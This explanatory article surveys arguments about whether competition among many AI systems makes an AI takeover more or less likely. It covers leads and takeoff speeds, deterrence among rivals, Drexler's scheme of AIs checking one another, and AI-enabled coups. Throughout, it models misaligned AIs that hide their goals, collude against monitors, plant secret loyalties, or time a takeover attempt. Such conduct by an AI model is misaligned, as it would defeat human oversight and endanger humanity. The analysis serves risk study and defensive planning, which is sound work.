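# Many competing AI systems and the odds of an AI takeover

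## What is being asked: takeover, rival AI systems and leads

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems, or a faction of people using them, gain lasting control that humans at large cannot reverse. The AI in these scenarios is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Several companies in more than one country are building powerful AI at the same time, so a system that tried to take over would probably do so in a world that held others, though discussions of the danger often picture only one such system facing humanity. The question is whether, if a misaligned AI tries to take over, the presence of other powerful AIs makes it more or less likely to succeed.

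People who have thought hard about how competition among many AI systems affects the odds of a takeover give opposite answers. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they count AIs differently or mean different things by "winning".

### Singletons, leads and takeoffs

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, even if the machine stayed almost invisible and enforced only a few background rules.

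A world is unipolar if one actor, called a singleton, can overrule all the others, and multipolar if no actor can. Arnold and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* describes a multipolar world as one in which no single AI or agent takes over.

Humans could fare well or badly under either a singleton or a multipolar world. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one would solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may never solve. A bad one takes a whole civilisation down with it, whereas a badly run state among many loses ground to its competitors, loses citizens to emigration, or reforms after looking at its neighbours. In a multipolar world, humans can lose control even though no single AI has won. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are out of power even though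 no single human or institution rules the world.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Such a lead could produce a singleton. How large it must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopedia entry, notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. Likewise, hacking skills good enough to break into undefended networks might fail against networks that other AIs had spent a year repairing. Dominating the world can also be harder than destroying it. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

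In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) hosted an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject. One reader proposed Cortés and Pizarro as examples, saying that each had conquered an empire with a few hundred men and no reinforcement from Europe. Others replied that European diseases were responsible for much of the Spaniards' success and that local rebels joined them in large numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could also have such help, perhaps as strategic adviser to one side in a war between humans. The case counts against the assumption that the presence of many powers makes the world safe, because some of the other powers in Mexico and Peru fought for the invader.

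Bostrom's last term, takeoff, is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. In *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. For a question about rivals, two broader categories are more useful. A fast takeoff takes days to months, which is too short for most competitors or governments to react, and a slow takeoff takes years to decades.

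Carlsmith distinguishes a fast takeoff from a concentrated one. A takeoff is concentrated if it leaves one actor with much more powerful AI than anyone else. A fast takeoff need not be concentrated, because several laboratories could all advance rapidly at the same time.

### What counts as one actor

An AI actor is a system, or a group of copies acting as one, that can pursue a strategy of its own. A developer trains a model once, producing a very large file of numbers called weights, and then runs as many copies of the model as the available chips allow. Counting AI actors is hard because the unit could be a running copy, a model, a developer's whole fleet of models, or a state that has taken charge of the fleet.

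*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, asks whether seventeen running instances of the model Claude are one agent or seventeen, and treats the question as unsolved. A copy may share only the original's weights, or also its standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Systems from different companies can also work together, so company boundaries do not show where one actor ends and another begins. Nobody can read a model's aims from its weights, so observers have to infer from behaviour which systems belong together.

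A million copies of one model may count as a single actor for takeover if they share a goal and can act on it together. If that goal is unintended, any copy's success is a success for the rest, so none has much reason to stop another. Carlsmith adds that copies may coordinate and share information far better than human groups do. Bostrom's definition also allows for this, because individuals who have all come to hold fundamentally the same values form one agency in his broad sense, even without central leadership.

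The same million copies could also be many actors. If their goals come mostly from the instructions each one receives, a copy working for one firm and a copy working for its competitor are opponents. A world with five AI companies might therefore contain one AI actor, five, or thousands, so the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of actors.

### Where the question sits in a chain of probabilities

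Carlsmith's 2021 report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examines the full argument that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. The report considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over humans would affect those plans. The chance that a takeover attempt succeeds is one step in the argument.

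He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it hold.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
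| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Most of the dispute about rival AIs concerns the fifth premise, the step from high-impact failures to human disempowerment. Carlsmith's 40% balances two considerations. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control, and he did not think one would automatically lead to the other, especially in a slower takeoff. But he also thought that a world that had already let things get that bad would be poorly placed to recover. The premise also counts power-seeking in aggregate, so many systems could satisfy it together without any one of them becoming dominant.

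He treated the numbers as rough. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the framing itself may bias readers towards low estimates, because it asks how humanity might reach a catastrophe rather than how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Carlsmith had already conceded part of this, noting that catastrophe can happen without all six premises being true, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound.

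Still, the chain helps show where people disagree. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith later compared his figures with those of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. They were more pessimistic than he was about the difficulty of alignment (58% against his 40%), but they put the step to disempowerment at 5%. Changing only that step in Carlsmith's chain to their figure lowers his total from about 5% to about 0.6%. Their estimates differ from his by a larger factor on this premise than on any other.

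### What changes when there are more actors

Adding another powerful AI actor changes the chance that some AI is misaligned, the chance that a misaligned AI tries to take over, and the chance that the attempt succeeds. The total risk is the product of these three chances, which may not all move in the same direction.

With many competing AI systems, the chance that at least one is misaligned probably goes up. Carlsmith argues that even if many developers are careful, some plausibly won't be, because they may be overconfident in their own system or care more about profit than about the harm a failure would do to everyone else. Competition can make this worse. Developers who skimp on safety may advance faster, and then the others either skimp too or leave the strongest systems in the hands of the least careful owners. But he doesn't treat this as inevitable. Drug companies also gain by being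 first, and regulation and liability seem to have kept them from a race to the bottom on safety. The chance of misalignment also rises less if AI systems tend to be misaligned together, because another system of the same kind adds little new risk.

It is less clear whether a misaligned AI would try to take over. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled AIs that attack, defend or pursue other projects, depending on which has the best expected result. In their model, a system that cannot tell whether it is ahead of its competitors has less reason to attack, because its attack is less likely to succeed and a competitor may attack while it is undefended. Both reasons become stronger with more competitors. But a leader that waits also risks being overtaken and attacked later, which is a reason to attack early. With only two AIs, they expect a potential attacker to attack almost always,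 unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Carlsmith describes another possibility, in which a misaligned system behaves well for a long time, then attempts a takeover because other misaligned systems have already caused widespread disorder.

That leaves the chance of success, which depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the attacker's abilities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that an AI that wants to rule alone must beat every competitor and divide its resources among the attacks. This seems right, but it applies only to an AI that wants to rule alone. A group of AIs willing to share the gains would have fewer enemies and more resources to fight them with. Carlsmith leaves open whether a misaligned AI would compete or cooperate with the others.

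Rivals can make a takeover attempt less likely to succeed without making the world safer. In an invented example with one AI actor, there is a 30% chance of misalignment, a 50% chance that a misaligned system tries to take over, and a 60% chance that the attempt works, so the total risk is 9%. With ten actors, the figures are 70%, 40% and 35%. An attempt is now a little over half as likely to succeed, but the total risk is 9.8%.

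### Two pictures of the future and four views

Two pictures of how AI will advance underlie most of the arguments. In one, a single laboratory's system becomes good enough at AI research to drive most of its own further improvement, a point that Bostrom calls crossover. Within weeks, it goes from matching skilled engineers to outclassing everyone, including rival systems. A competitor two months behind is still two months behind, but that gap is now the difference between an able assistant and a superintelligence. Carlsmith notes that faster growth can turn a shorter lead in calendar time into a larger absolute advantage.

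In the other picture, many systems improve side by side over years, and no developer gets far ahead. By the time any of them could threaten governments, comparable systems are running power grids, banks, armies and network security. Failures start early and are small, and lawmakers and engineers can respond to each one. Carlsmith calls these failures warning shots and doubts that they will be enough. Countries with different interests are still arguing about emissions, for example, more than a century after the first calculations of the greenhouse effect in 1896. But an AI that attempted a takeover in this world would meet others of about its own strength, as opponents or possible partners.

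There are four views on these pictures, and they differ on how long leads last, whether defenders can hold off attacks, how similar AI systems are, and whom a misaligned AI would bargain with.

- A system that gets far enough ahead wins, and the number of AIs behind it makes little difference.
- Many systems of comparable strength watch, resist and deter one another, so that none of them can win.
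- Misaligned AIs have more to gain from each other than from humans, so rivals would combine and take over together.
- Humans lose power anyway, as competing AI systems come to run the economy and the state, even if no system ever defeats the rest.

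## The view that the system that gets far enough ahead wins

If an AI can do most of the work of improving itself, the first actor to have one may get too far ahead for any rival to stop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine and collects statements of it from people in and around the AI industry.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. In *The free world must prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He expected the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, partly because robot factories could build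 thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The AI company Anthropic similarly predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would "be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

These writers mostly imagine a country or company as the winner, and they assume the winner can control its AI. If it can't, the AI has the lead instead of the country or company.

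### From a lead to domination

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* starts with the speed at which a system improves:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the argument, explains that the effort should rise as AI reaches human level because success attracts investment and a project can buy more hardware. After crossover, much of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each improvement makes it better at producing the next one. Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall, and thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

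Faster growth widens the gap in ability even when the lag in time stays the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and that recalcitrance stays constant. Intelligence then doubles at regular intervals, and a follower that starts six months behind stays six months behind. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if each doubling takes a year, and 64 times as capable if it takes a month. If recalcitrance falls too, the doublings come closer together and the leader reaches the faster doublings first. Nobody has a unit for measuring intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, so these figures are only illustrative.

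The leader then has to use its advantage before the follower goes through the same growth. In *Superintelligence*, a machine that reaches strong superintelligence months before any other may have enough time to stop the others from ever challenging it. Shutting down its rivals' AI programmes would be enough, without destroying the rivals themselves. Amadori and colleagues list the means that believers in the doctrine expect the leader to use, including drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.

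A human state with the same advantage might not use it. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for several years after 1945 and did not try to conquer the world. Readers in the discussion KatjaGrace hosted disagreed about whether it could have succeeded. One thought a surprise attack on Soviet cities would have worked, and another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans in 1941 and 1942. A third, drawing on Bostrom, said risk aversion would have stopped the Americans anyway. Few governments would accept a 50% chance of destruction in exchange for a 50% chance of ruling the world.

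An AI might accept those odds if it values resources in proportion to their amount, because it would then prefer a 50% chance of controlling everything to a guaranteed 10% share. A president who already lives well has much less to gain from owning a galaxy. States also have generals, voters and allies who may refuse to go along, while an AI's copies may all want the same thing. But a misaligned AI that wanted something modest, or cared a lot about its own survival, could be as cautious as any government.

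The step from rapid improvement to improvement faster than everyone else's combined needs the most support. KatjaGrace pointed out that before crossover, most of the improvement in the leading system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. Readers in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion raised the related objection that projects attract more money and talent all the time without growing to rival the whole world. And if reading the internet or buying more chips gives an AI a big boost, its developers will probably have done both well before it reaches human level.

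One estimate in the discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even that gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

Another reader objected that an AI could win without producing half of everything, because it could steal, or take control of a few armies. This is a fair objection, since Cortés conquered Mexico without having half of its income. But Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant AI company's assets than the company would be to get away with stealing from the rest of the world. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they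 took most people by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on whether one project can outgrow the world

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this view in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts as a book. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

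Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson did not think a few more key ideas would have been enough for Engelbart, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He asked why a small team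 of AIs, or a single AI, would escape this limit.

Yudkowsky's answer was recursivity, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive, but nobody could redesign the human brains the team thought with. An AI that improves its own ability to design AI has improved the designer as well. Yudkowsky thought this kind of feedback explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also thought that an AI could seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs, whereas a lawnmower maker cannot seize and defend the world's supply of steel.

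Hanson did not accept that AIs would gain more from their past successes than human teams do. His view has some support, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without any chip company outgrowing the world economy. But that process has always needed people, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens when it no longer does.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their reputations suggest. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, and Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. On Hanson's list, leads grow when past wins help a competitor win again, when the first to arrive can easily grab a resource, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leads shrink when competitors buy inputs from each other, copy each other, or share technical standards.

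Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which factors would matter most for AI. Hanson pointed to history. One early form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative on Earth, but the inventors of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage over everyone else. He thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, and he expected that trend to continue. Yudkowsky expected an AI's ability to improve itself to widen its lead faster than leaks could narrow it.

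*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely. His point about interdependence has held up better, because a modern AI developer buys its chips and electricity from other companies, which gain when it does.

### Continuous progress and hoarded ideas

According to the same essay, the leading defender of gradual progress is now Christiano, whose 2018 post "Takeoff speeds" revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. In his definition, which the research group AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than any large economy has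 sustained. Christiano expected the whole transition to take only a few years.

He reasons that an AI able to transform the world will come after AIs that are slightly worse at the same things. If an AI tried to design better chips for itself, for example, people using weaker AIs would already have made most of the easy improvements. By the time the most powerful AI appeared, weaker systems would have changed the world a great deal, and its nearest competitors would be only a little less capable.

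People who expect a sudden jump often point to chimpanzees. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have built spacecraft, so a small change in an AI's design could perhaps have an equally large effect. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology. Once it began to favour that ability in our ancestors, progress could be quick because the easy improvements had not yet been made. AI developers are already looking for useful abilities, so he expected fewer easy improvements to remain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, though it considers the question open.

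However, one project can still get far ahead of the others when progress is continuous. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that such a lead could be decisive even if Christiano was right about the speed of progress. Christiano's slogan was that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of about 30 years would have been decisive during the Industrial Revolution itself. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years, which is reasonably common in technology.

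One critic of the historical comparison replied that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, since the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. A technological lead can also win battles without giving lasting control. The critic added that American forces in Afghanistan faced an enemy armed largely with weapons from before 1990 and still failed to get the political result they wanted.

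Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has that the follower lacks and the time the follower would take to get them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, which gives it a three-year lead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 secrets give the leader a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo thought domination at that speed would still take a three-year lead, which would require 3,000 secret ideas. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get most of the same acceleration. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that shared progress makes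 domination less likely.

He kept part of the view. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. This is a guess. For the view to hold, the leader has to make a large share of the world's progress and keep the results to itself.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed about less than they had thought. Christiano agreed that a major state could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do it.

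He reasoned that a company that sells its inventions earns money for computing power and can pay to use other people's inventions, while a company that keeps its inventions to itself loses that income and falls behind. To have more computing power than all of its competitors combined, such a company would already have to account for a large fraction of world spending, and at that size it would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

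Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company might pay for secrecy for a few years, and that a government could tax a booming economy to fund a secret project. He also thought that a company, or an AI that had taken over a company, wouldn't need to defeat the United States government if it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a company can sell the use of a product without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

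The remaining disagreement is over whether a project smaller than a state can keep enough secrets for long enough, and whether it can capture a state if it does. Christiano's case is stronger if AI progress depends mostly on computing power, energy and data, which a company has to buy, while Kokotajlo's is stronger if it depends on insights that a few people can keep secret. The point about Google weakens Christiano's argument more than anything Kokotajlo said, because AI companies can likewise earn money from their models while keeping the weights and training methods secret.

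### When the winner is a person

The same kind of lead could help a few people seize power. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar focus mainly on heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

Even dictators currently depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy, and enough people to go to work. Any of these people can refuse. If AI systems and robots that obey one person replace them, refusal is no longer much of a threat, and that person can also replace the coup's own supporters.

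Secret loyalties would make such a plan harder to notice. A company's chief executive could direct AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. The models might seem to obey the law while they spread through the government and the army. Thousands of apparently separate AI systems could then amount to a single AI actor. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but only as demonstrations.

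The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. They could use millions of copies to plan a coup, design weapons or hack military robots. They might not need to control many forces, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions once the plotters stopped other units from intervening.

When one project is far ahead of its competitors, it becomes easier for people to use its AI in a coup and for the AI itself to take over. Outside inspectors would struggle to detect hidden loyalties or misaligned goals in systems more capable than any of their own tools. People resisting a coup or an AI takeover would also have no comparable AI to help them. Putting all of a country's AI development into one national project could therefore increase both dangers, even if it made the work easier to protect from foreign spies.

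Davidson and his co-authors expect many of the same precautions to help against a person seizing power and an AI doing so. These include testing models for hidden goals, monitoring what they do, and preventing insiders from tampering with their training. A person or an AI that took control of the country with the best AI would not yet control the world, but would be in a much better position to try to.

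### How extra rivals affect the result

Adding competitors can make a large lead less likely. Hanson noted that with more competitors, the best one beats the average by more but beats the second best by less. If each competitor's ability is an independent draw from the same bell curve, the expected gap between the top two is about 1.1 standard deviations with two competitors and about 0.5 with ten. This effect can disappear if a single rare breakthrough decides the race, because the project that finds it may be far ahead no matter how many others were looking.

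Once one system has a decisive lead, more rivals make little difference. If the leader needs two weeks to disable the others, competitors that are two months behind are too late, however many there are. A competitor a few days behind might be able to stop the leader, but only if it is already in a position to act. A nearly equal AI could matter a great deal if it were already guarding military networks and power grids when the attack began, but it would not be much help if it were answering customer emails.

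## The view that many systems keep one another from winning

If no AI gets far ahead of the rest, the others may be able to stop any one that tries to take over. OpenAI's founders put forward an early version of this view when they announced the organisation in December 2015. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, its first co-chairs, explained it in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

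Musk said that some people wanted a few AIs and others wanted many, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether giving everyone the technology would also help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and can together contain those who aren't, and he expected many AIs to "stop the occasional bad actors" in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

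Altman was talking mostly about bad people with obedient AIs. Alexander objected that a superintelligent AI might not obey anyone, and joked that people should cry tears of joy if Dr. Evil could control one. The comparison with human society also depends on most AIs being good. If most are misaligned, they need some other reason to stop an attacker.

### How rivals could stop an attempt

A rival AI might notice a takeover attempt that humans would miss. An attacker has to acquire computing power, money or weapons, and a system of similar ability has a better chance than humans do of working out why. The rival also gains from reporting what it sees, because doing so removes a competitor and makes humans trust it more. But an AI that handles a bank's payments cannot see what a model is doing inside another company's data centre. A report also helps only if somebody believes it and acts on it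 quickly.

Rivals that survive an attack can retaliate, for example by disabling the attacker's data centres. An AI that expects this may never attack. The threat won't deter an AI that can disable its rivals before they retaliate, or one that expects to be shut down anyway and so has little to lose.

Rivals, or the companies that run them, also hold resources that an attacker needs, such as chip factories and power stations. This is the interdependence Hanson describes, since an AI that destroys a competitor's electricity supply may also cut off its own. Interdependence gives protection only until an AI can run enough factories and power stations by itself.

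Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein pointed out that an AI has to beat every rival to rule alone. Suppose it has an 80% chance of beating each one. If the contests are independent, it has about a 33% chance of beating five rivals and an 11% chance of beating ten. But if all ten use the same software, and any flaw that disables one disables the rest, its chance of beating them all is still 80%.

Even an AI that doesn't care about humans can have a reason to defend the existing order. A misaligned trading system, for example, might control assets that are worth something only while courts enforce contracts and banks honour payments. It could lose them all if an AI with different goals took over. Humans could strengthen this reason to resist a takeover by making agreements with misaligned AIs. The reason is weaker for an AI that expects its developers to retrain it next month, because it has less to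 lose if the existing order ends.

### Drexler's prepared world

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the most detailed plan for using AIs to restrain other AIs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejected the assumption that very advanced AI must be a single mind with its own goals. He expected it to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translation, engineering design or AI research. The collection would be general because one of its services would be to develop new ones.

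On this view, any dangerous AI would appear in a world that already has many capable systems. Developers can train a single AI design on different data and run it any number of times for different purposes. Drexler therefore found it hard to imagine one system being more capable than all the others combined.

He also thought that people confuse great ability with a great advantage. Bostrom had defined a "superpower" as a skill, such as hacking, in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, so only one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. An AI that can find software flaws no human would ever find has an enormous ability, but it doesn't have a superpower if other AIs have already found and repaired those flaws.

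Drexler proposes making those repairs before any dangerous AI exists. AI systems would first compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others designing defences. The simulations would favour the attackers, and the defenders would keep adding resources until they won by a wide margin. Security services would then put the defences in place, watch for anyone acquiring dangerous physical capabilities, and block threats as they appeared. He argues that with enough preparation, humans could live alongside superintelligent AIs that did not share their values. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has since made a broader case for developing defensive technology first.

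Drexler's plan requires a surveillance system that covers every potentially dangerous actor, and whoever ran it would be in a good position to take over. He wanted the security services to be impartial but acknowledged that he had not worked out how to keep them so. The defenders would also need time to prepare without opposition. His proposal is therefore better evidence that people could build a world in which AIs restrain one another than that competition will produce one.

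The AIs doing the checking might also conspire. Drexler argued that people can prevent this by choosing the right conditions. Collusion is harder among many different AIs that have limited contact and make one-off decisions, especially if a single defector can expose the plan. Engineers often want these conditions anyway. For example, they get better answers when several systems propose solutions and others look for mistakes.

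In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he described how this could work for a large project. Competing AIs would draft plans, and humans would choose among them with advice from other AIs that competed to find problems. Specialised systems would carry out the steps, while separate ones monitored the budget and progress. An AI that hid a dangerous feature in its plan would depend on none of the critics reporting it.

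Drexler claims only that people can arrange AIs so that collusion fails, and they may not do so. AI companies have mostly built a few general-purpose models and run many copies of them, rather than the varied collection of specialists he describes. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo said that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. If a company uses copies of one model as both planner and critic, the critic may share whatever goal led the planner to cheat.

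### Whether a minority of aligned AIs could protect humans

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for preferring many AIs to a single winner, even if most of them are misaligned. They imagine that each new superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match those of humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, but if many survive, about 10% of them are aligned and can advocate for humans. They think humans are more likely to survive with these advocates than with a single winner.

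The argument assumes that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If that chance is 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten AIs is aligned, and a more than 99% chance that at least one of fifty is. But if AIs tend to be misaligned together, a large population may be no safer than a single AI.

It also assumes that a 10% minority has some bargaining power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humans and their advocates to small states, which can have influence by joining coalitions. Their influence depends on how the others are divided. Suppose any group with more than half the total power gets its way. If the misaligned AIs form two blocs with 45% each, either bloc can win with the support of the aligned 10%. The aligned AIs then have as much bargaining power as a bloc more than four times their size. But if one misaligned bloc has 60% and another has 30%,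 the larger bloc can win alone and the aligned AIs have no bargaining power.

If 10% of the AIs were aligned, they might have much less than 10% of the power. They would have to protect people whom their enemies could threaten, and they would refuse to use some weapons, such as engineered diseases, that misaligned AIs might use. But their demands may be easy to meet. The Earth holds a tiny share of the resources in space, so the other AIs might agree to leave it to humans to avoid a fight. Humans would survive under such an agreement, but they might still have lost control of the future.

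Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge another danger, which is that AIs might fight long wars and kill humans as bystanders. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *w* be the probability that war between AIs destroys humanity, and let *q* be the probability that the aligned minority protects humanity if it doesn't. Many AIs are safer than one if

(1 − *w*) × *q* > 0.1

If war has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, many AIs are still safer than a single winner as long as the aligned minority has a little more than a 20% chance of protecting humanity when war doesn't destroy it. So the argument can hold even if the minority would probably fail. It is much weaker if alignment is easy. If 80% of AIs are aligned, a single winner has an 80% chance of being safe, and many AIs would be more dangerous if war had even a 25% chance of destroying humanity.

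The calculation also assumes that the single winner is a random draw from all the AIs. The winner might be better than a random draw if a careful developer has a large lead, but would probably be worse if the race rewards carelessness. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for many AIs tentative.

### Attempts that come too early

Critics of slow takeover scenarios have argued that rivals would push misaligned AIs into attacking before they are ready. In a typical scenario, a misaligned AI behaves well for years while it accumulates money and knowledge, then attacks once it is sure of winning. This assumes that waiting is safe. If every misaligned AI wants the whole world for its own purposes, each new one is a future enemy, including the next version of the same model if its developers have changed its goals.

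Suppose an AI has to defeat humanity and then all the other AIs. Its chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, and every AI has an equal chance of winning the fight that follows. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, the AI's overall chance improves with time, so it should wait until it is almost certain to defeat humanity. If the number triples each year, its overall chance falls by a third every year, so it should attack at once, even though an attack on humanity then has a 99% chance of failing.

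These numbers are invented, but they imply that the weakest and most slowly improving AIs have the most reason to gamble. People would then see a series of clumsy takeover attempts long before any AI was strong enough to succeed.

Failed attempts are useful only if people learn from them. A hundred independent attacks with a 1% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If every failure leads to better defences that halve the next attacker's chance, the chance of at least one success is about 2%. The real figure could be closer to 63% if developers fix only the particular fault and carry on, which is roughly what Carlsmith feared when he doubted that warning shots would be enough.

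The argument also depends on each AI seeking control of the whole world. An AI that would accept a share could wait for others to join it, and its chance of success would then rise with the number of AIs.

### One project or several

The disagreement about OpenAI's plan is also about how many projects should build the most powerful AI. Alexander described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't worry about safety and therefore works faster. Dr. Good's best hope is to attract the top researchers. But if she publishes her results, Dr. Amoral can use their work and still skip the tests, so the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI develops.

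Alexander also doubted that many AIs were needed to prevent one company from dominating. If AI advanced slowly, the government would notice a company becoming, say, a quarter as powerful as itself and step in. If AI advanced very fast, anyone else's AI would have little time to make a difference.

But this leaves the government as the main check on AI, and the government may be the problem. That is partly why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worried about a single national project. With several projects, inspectors can use one company's models to test another's, and a plotter who gains control of one project still has to deal with the others.

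Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties both within and across countries. This is more cautious than OpenAI's original proposal, because a company that keeps its weights secret can refuse dangerous requests and avoid equipping unscrupulous people. But the company can also cut off everyone else's access in a crisis, so customers who only rent an AI may be unable to resist its owner.

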